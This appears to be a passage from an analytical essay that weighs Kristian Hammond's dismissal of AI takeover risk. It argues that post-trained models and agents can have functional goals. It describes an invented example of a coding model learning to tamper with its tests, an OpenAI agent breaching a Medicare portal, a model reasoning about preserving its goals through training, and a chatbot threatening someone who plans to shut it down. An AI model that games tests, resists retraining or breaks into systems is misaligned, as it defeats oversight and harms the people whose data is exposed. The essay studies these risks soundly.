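Hammond has been much more direct about danger. Geoffrey Hinton, often called a godfather of AI for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about where the technology was heading. Later that month, in WTTW's *Debate Continues Over Danger, Usefulness of AI* (2023), the presenter asked Hammond whether people should share Hinton's larger concerns, and he replied, "No, not today."

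Hammond compared Hinton to a man whose friend gets very drunk in a bar and says he is driving home. The man lectures him about alcoholism and its long-term effects when he should be taking away the keys. For Hammond, the drive home stood for harms that AI was already causing, including bias, systems that exclude people, systems designed to be somewhat addictive, and systems that cause depression in girls and young women.

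According to CASMI, Hammond responded that same month to a public statement about the "risk of extinction" from AI by calling for a focus on current risks. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction". According to a CBS News headline that October, he described most AI-domination scenarios as "quite stupid".

The bar story is an argument for putting present harms first, and it doesn't depend on whether language models have goals. The comparison even implies that the long-term danger could be real, since alcoholism does ruin people's health. That ranking was reasonable in 2023, but dealing with present harms and dealing with long-term danger compete less in AI policy than they do in the bar. Somebody can take the keys tonight and bring up the drinking tomorrow, and different people can do each.

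The think tank Brookings has published a version of the argument that allows for this, in which policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but will need measures to protect people as AI approaches human-level generality. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay in Noema, sets out checkpoints on the path to extinction that would show when the risk had become more pressing. Hammond gave no checkpoints with his "not today", so readers cannot tell from it when the answer should change.

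More than three years later, two other Chicago-area academics gave similar answers in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026). Hank Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, didn't think AI "by itself" threatened humanity yet. Dan Linna of Northwestern said most experts would say a real threat is many breakthroughs away. Hoffmann still saw some benefit in slowing down, because he doesn't think anyone knows what to do when AI writes software faster than people can check it.

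### The argument that predictors have no goals

A stronger argument would make the date irrelevant. Hammond's account of next-word prediction suggests one, but the following version is a reconstruction and he has not put it in these terms:

1. A language model only predicts likely words.
2. A system that only predicts has no goals.
3. An AI system could take over only if it had goals.
4. So language models pose no risk of takeover.

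In CASMI's list, Hammond comes closest to the subject in an October 2024 note on OpenAI's Swarm, software for coordinating several AI agents, and its reasoning model o1. He argued that both hark back to an earlier era of AI, which is a point about how new they are and doesn't commit him to any view about goals.

The reconstructed argument depends on what "goals" means. If a goal is something a system consciously wants, the second premise may well be true, but the third is false. A chess program wants nothing, yet it wins games and finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. It has a functional goal, which is a lasting tendency to steer towards an outcome, with or without feelings or conscious wants.

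One functional goal can also lead to another. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess purely from the results of games against itself, usually protects its queen because winning without one is harder. People who worry about AI takeover think that money, computing power and not being switched off would be useful in the same way to a capable system with almost any aim. So if "goals" means functional goals, the third premise is plausible and the second is in doubt.

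Pretraining gives the second premise some support, because nothing in it rewards the model for bringing anything about. Post-training on rewards works differently. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can try to fix the bug, which earns the reward 30% of the time, or it can tamper with the tests, which earns it 95% of the time. At first it tries to fix the bug in 90% of its attempts. In the simplest form of this training, the average push on the score of option $i$ is

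$$\Delta s_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model picks the option, $r_i$ is the average reward for picking it, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over all attempts, here 0.365. Fixing the bug gets a push of 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.365), or about −0.06, and tampering gets +0.06. (These figures are invented too.) The model becomes more likely to cheat, although it seldom did so at first. Unlike in pretraining, an option's score rises here because of what happened after the model chose it.

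This makes "only predicts" a misleading description of a model after post-training. It doesn't show that the tendency to cheat lasts or extends beyond coding tests, and a takeover would require much more than that tendency.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer the sceptic a better defence in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that a chatbot plays whatever character fits the conversation so far. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start, but a chatbot may not have settled on anything. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a chatbot that threatens somebody who plans to shut it down may be continuing a familiar science-fiction plot, with no settled wish to survive.

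That is a good reason to doubt that the threat expresses a desire, but not to call the system safe if it can send emails or run code. As Shanahan and his co-authors point out themselves, an email that a model sends in character still reaches a real inbox. Role play does make it less likely that a model has a lasting goal that carries over from one task to the next, since a character can disappear when the conversation changes.

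### Agents and the incidents of 2026

In the 2025 profile by Morris, Hammond calls chatbots "responsive systems". The phrase fits a chatbot that answers a question and then waits. An agent is a system built on a language model that takes many steps and uses tools to finish a task. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to search a folder, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next instruction. Each step is still a response, but after a while the model is mostly responding to the effects of its own actions. Agents were already common when the profile appeared. A November 2025 survey cited in MIT News' *What is agentic AI today* (2026) found that 35% of businesses had deployed them and another 44% planned to do so soon.

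Agents can now work like this for hours. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would finish only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To do much better, it must either get nearly every step right or be able to notice that something has gone wrong and try another way. That ability amounts to a functional goal, at least for the length of the task.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people rise as a user cedes more control to an agent. The risks can rise this way even if the agent doesn't want anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026),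 the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Conduct like this can be explained without blaming the agent. In a discussion among academics published by AIhub (2026), Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared talk of "rogue agents" to the excuses of somebody who takes an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, protests that the dog is so wild. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State agreed that the agent hadn't decided anything by itself and that a company had designed and tested it badly.

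They are right about who is responsible. But weak restrictions matter only if the agent tries to do something they should prevent, so bad design and a functional goal can both be part of the explanation. An agent that has learned to finish tasks, without clear limits on how, may treat a login page as one more obstacle. It can do this without hostility or any plan beyond the task.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University compared agents to old computer viruses that still run on machines nobody has retired. People lose control of viruses even though viruses have no wishes. He added that today's agents need access to a language model to work, so a company can stop them by cutting it off. To do that, the company has to tell agents apart, and agents don't yet have secure identities.

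Other commentators made much stranger claims about OpenAI's troubles. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a podcast summary in which three "secret AI civilizations" arose at the company one after another and the third took over part of it. He wrote the article in response to the anxiety such accounts were causing. A break-in is evidence that an agent was working towards some outcome during a task, but a civilisation would need purposes that last beyond the task.

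Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, has found some evidence of a model looking beyond its current task. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

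This reasoning may also have an innocent explanation. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, apparently on its developers' behalf, and may have been imitating the many things people have written about AI systems that resist retraining. A model's written reasoning also isn't always a true account of how it reached its answer, as Claude's description of adding 36 and 59 showed. But once a model has written down a thought about future models, that thought can affect what it does next, even if it was imitated.

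In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

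This also amounts to "not today", which supports Hammond's answer about Hinton. It doesn't support the argument that word predictors cannot have dangerous goals, because if that were true, METR would not have needed to ask how capable the models were. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also weakens as the models improve, and METR was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.
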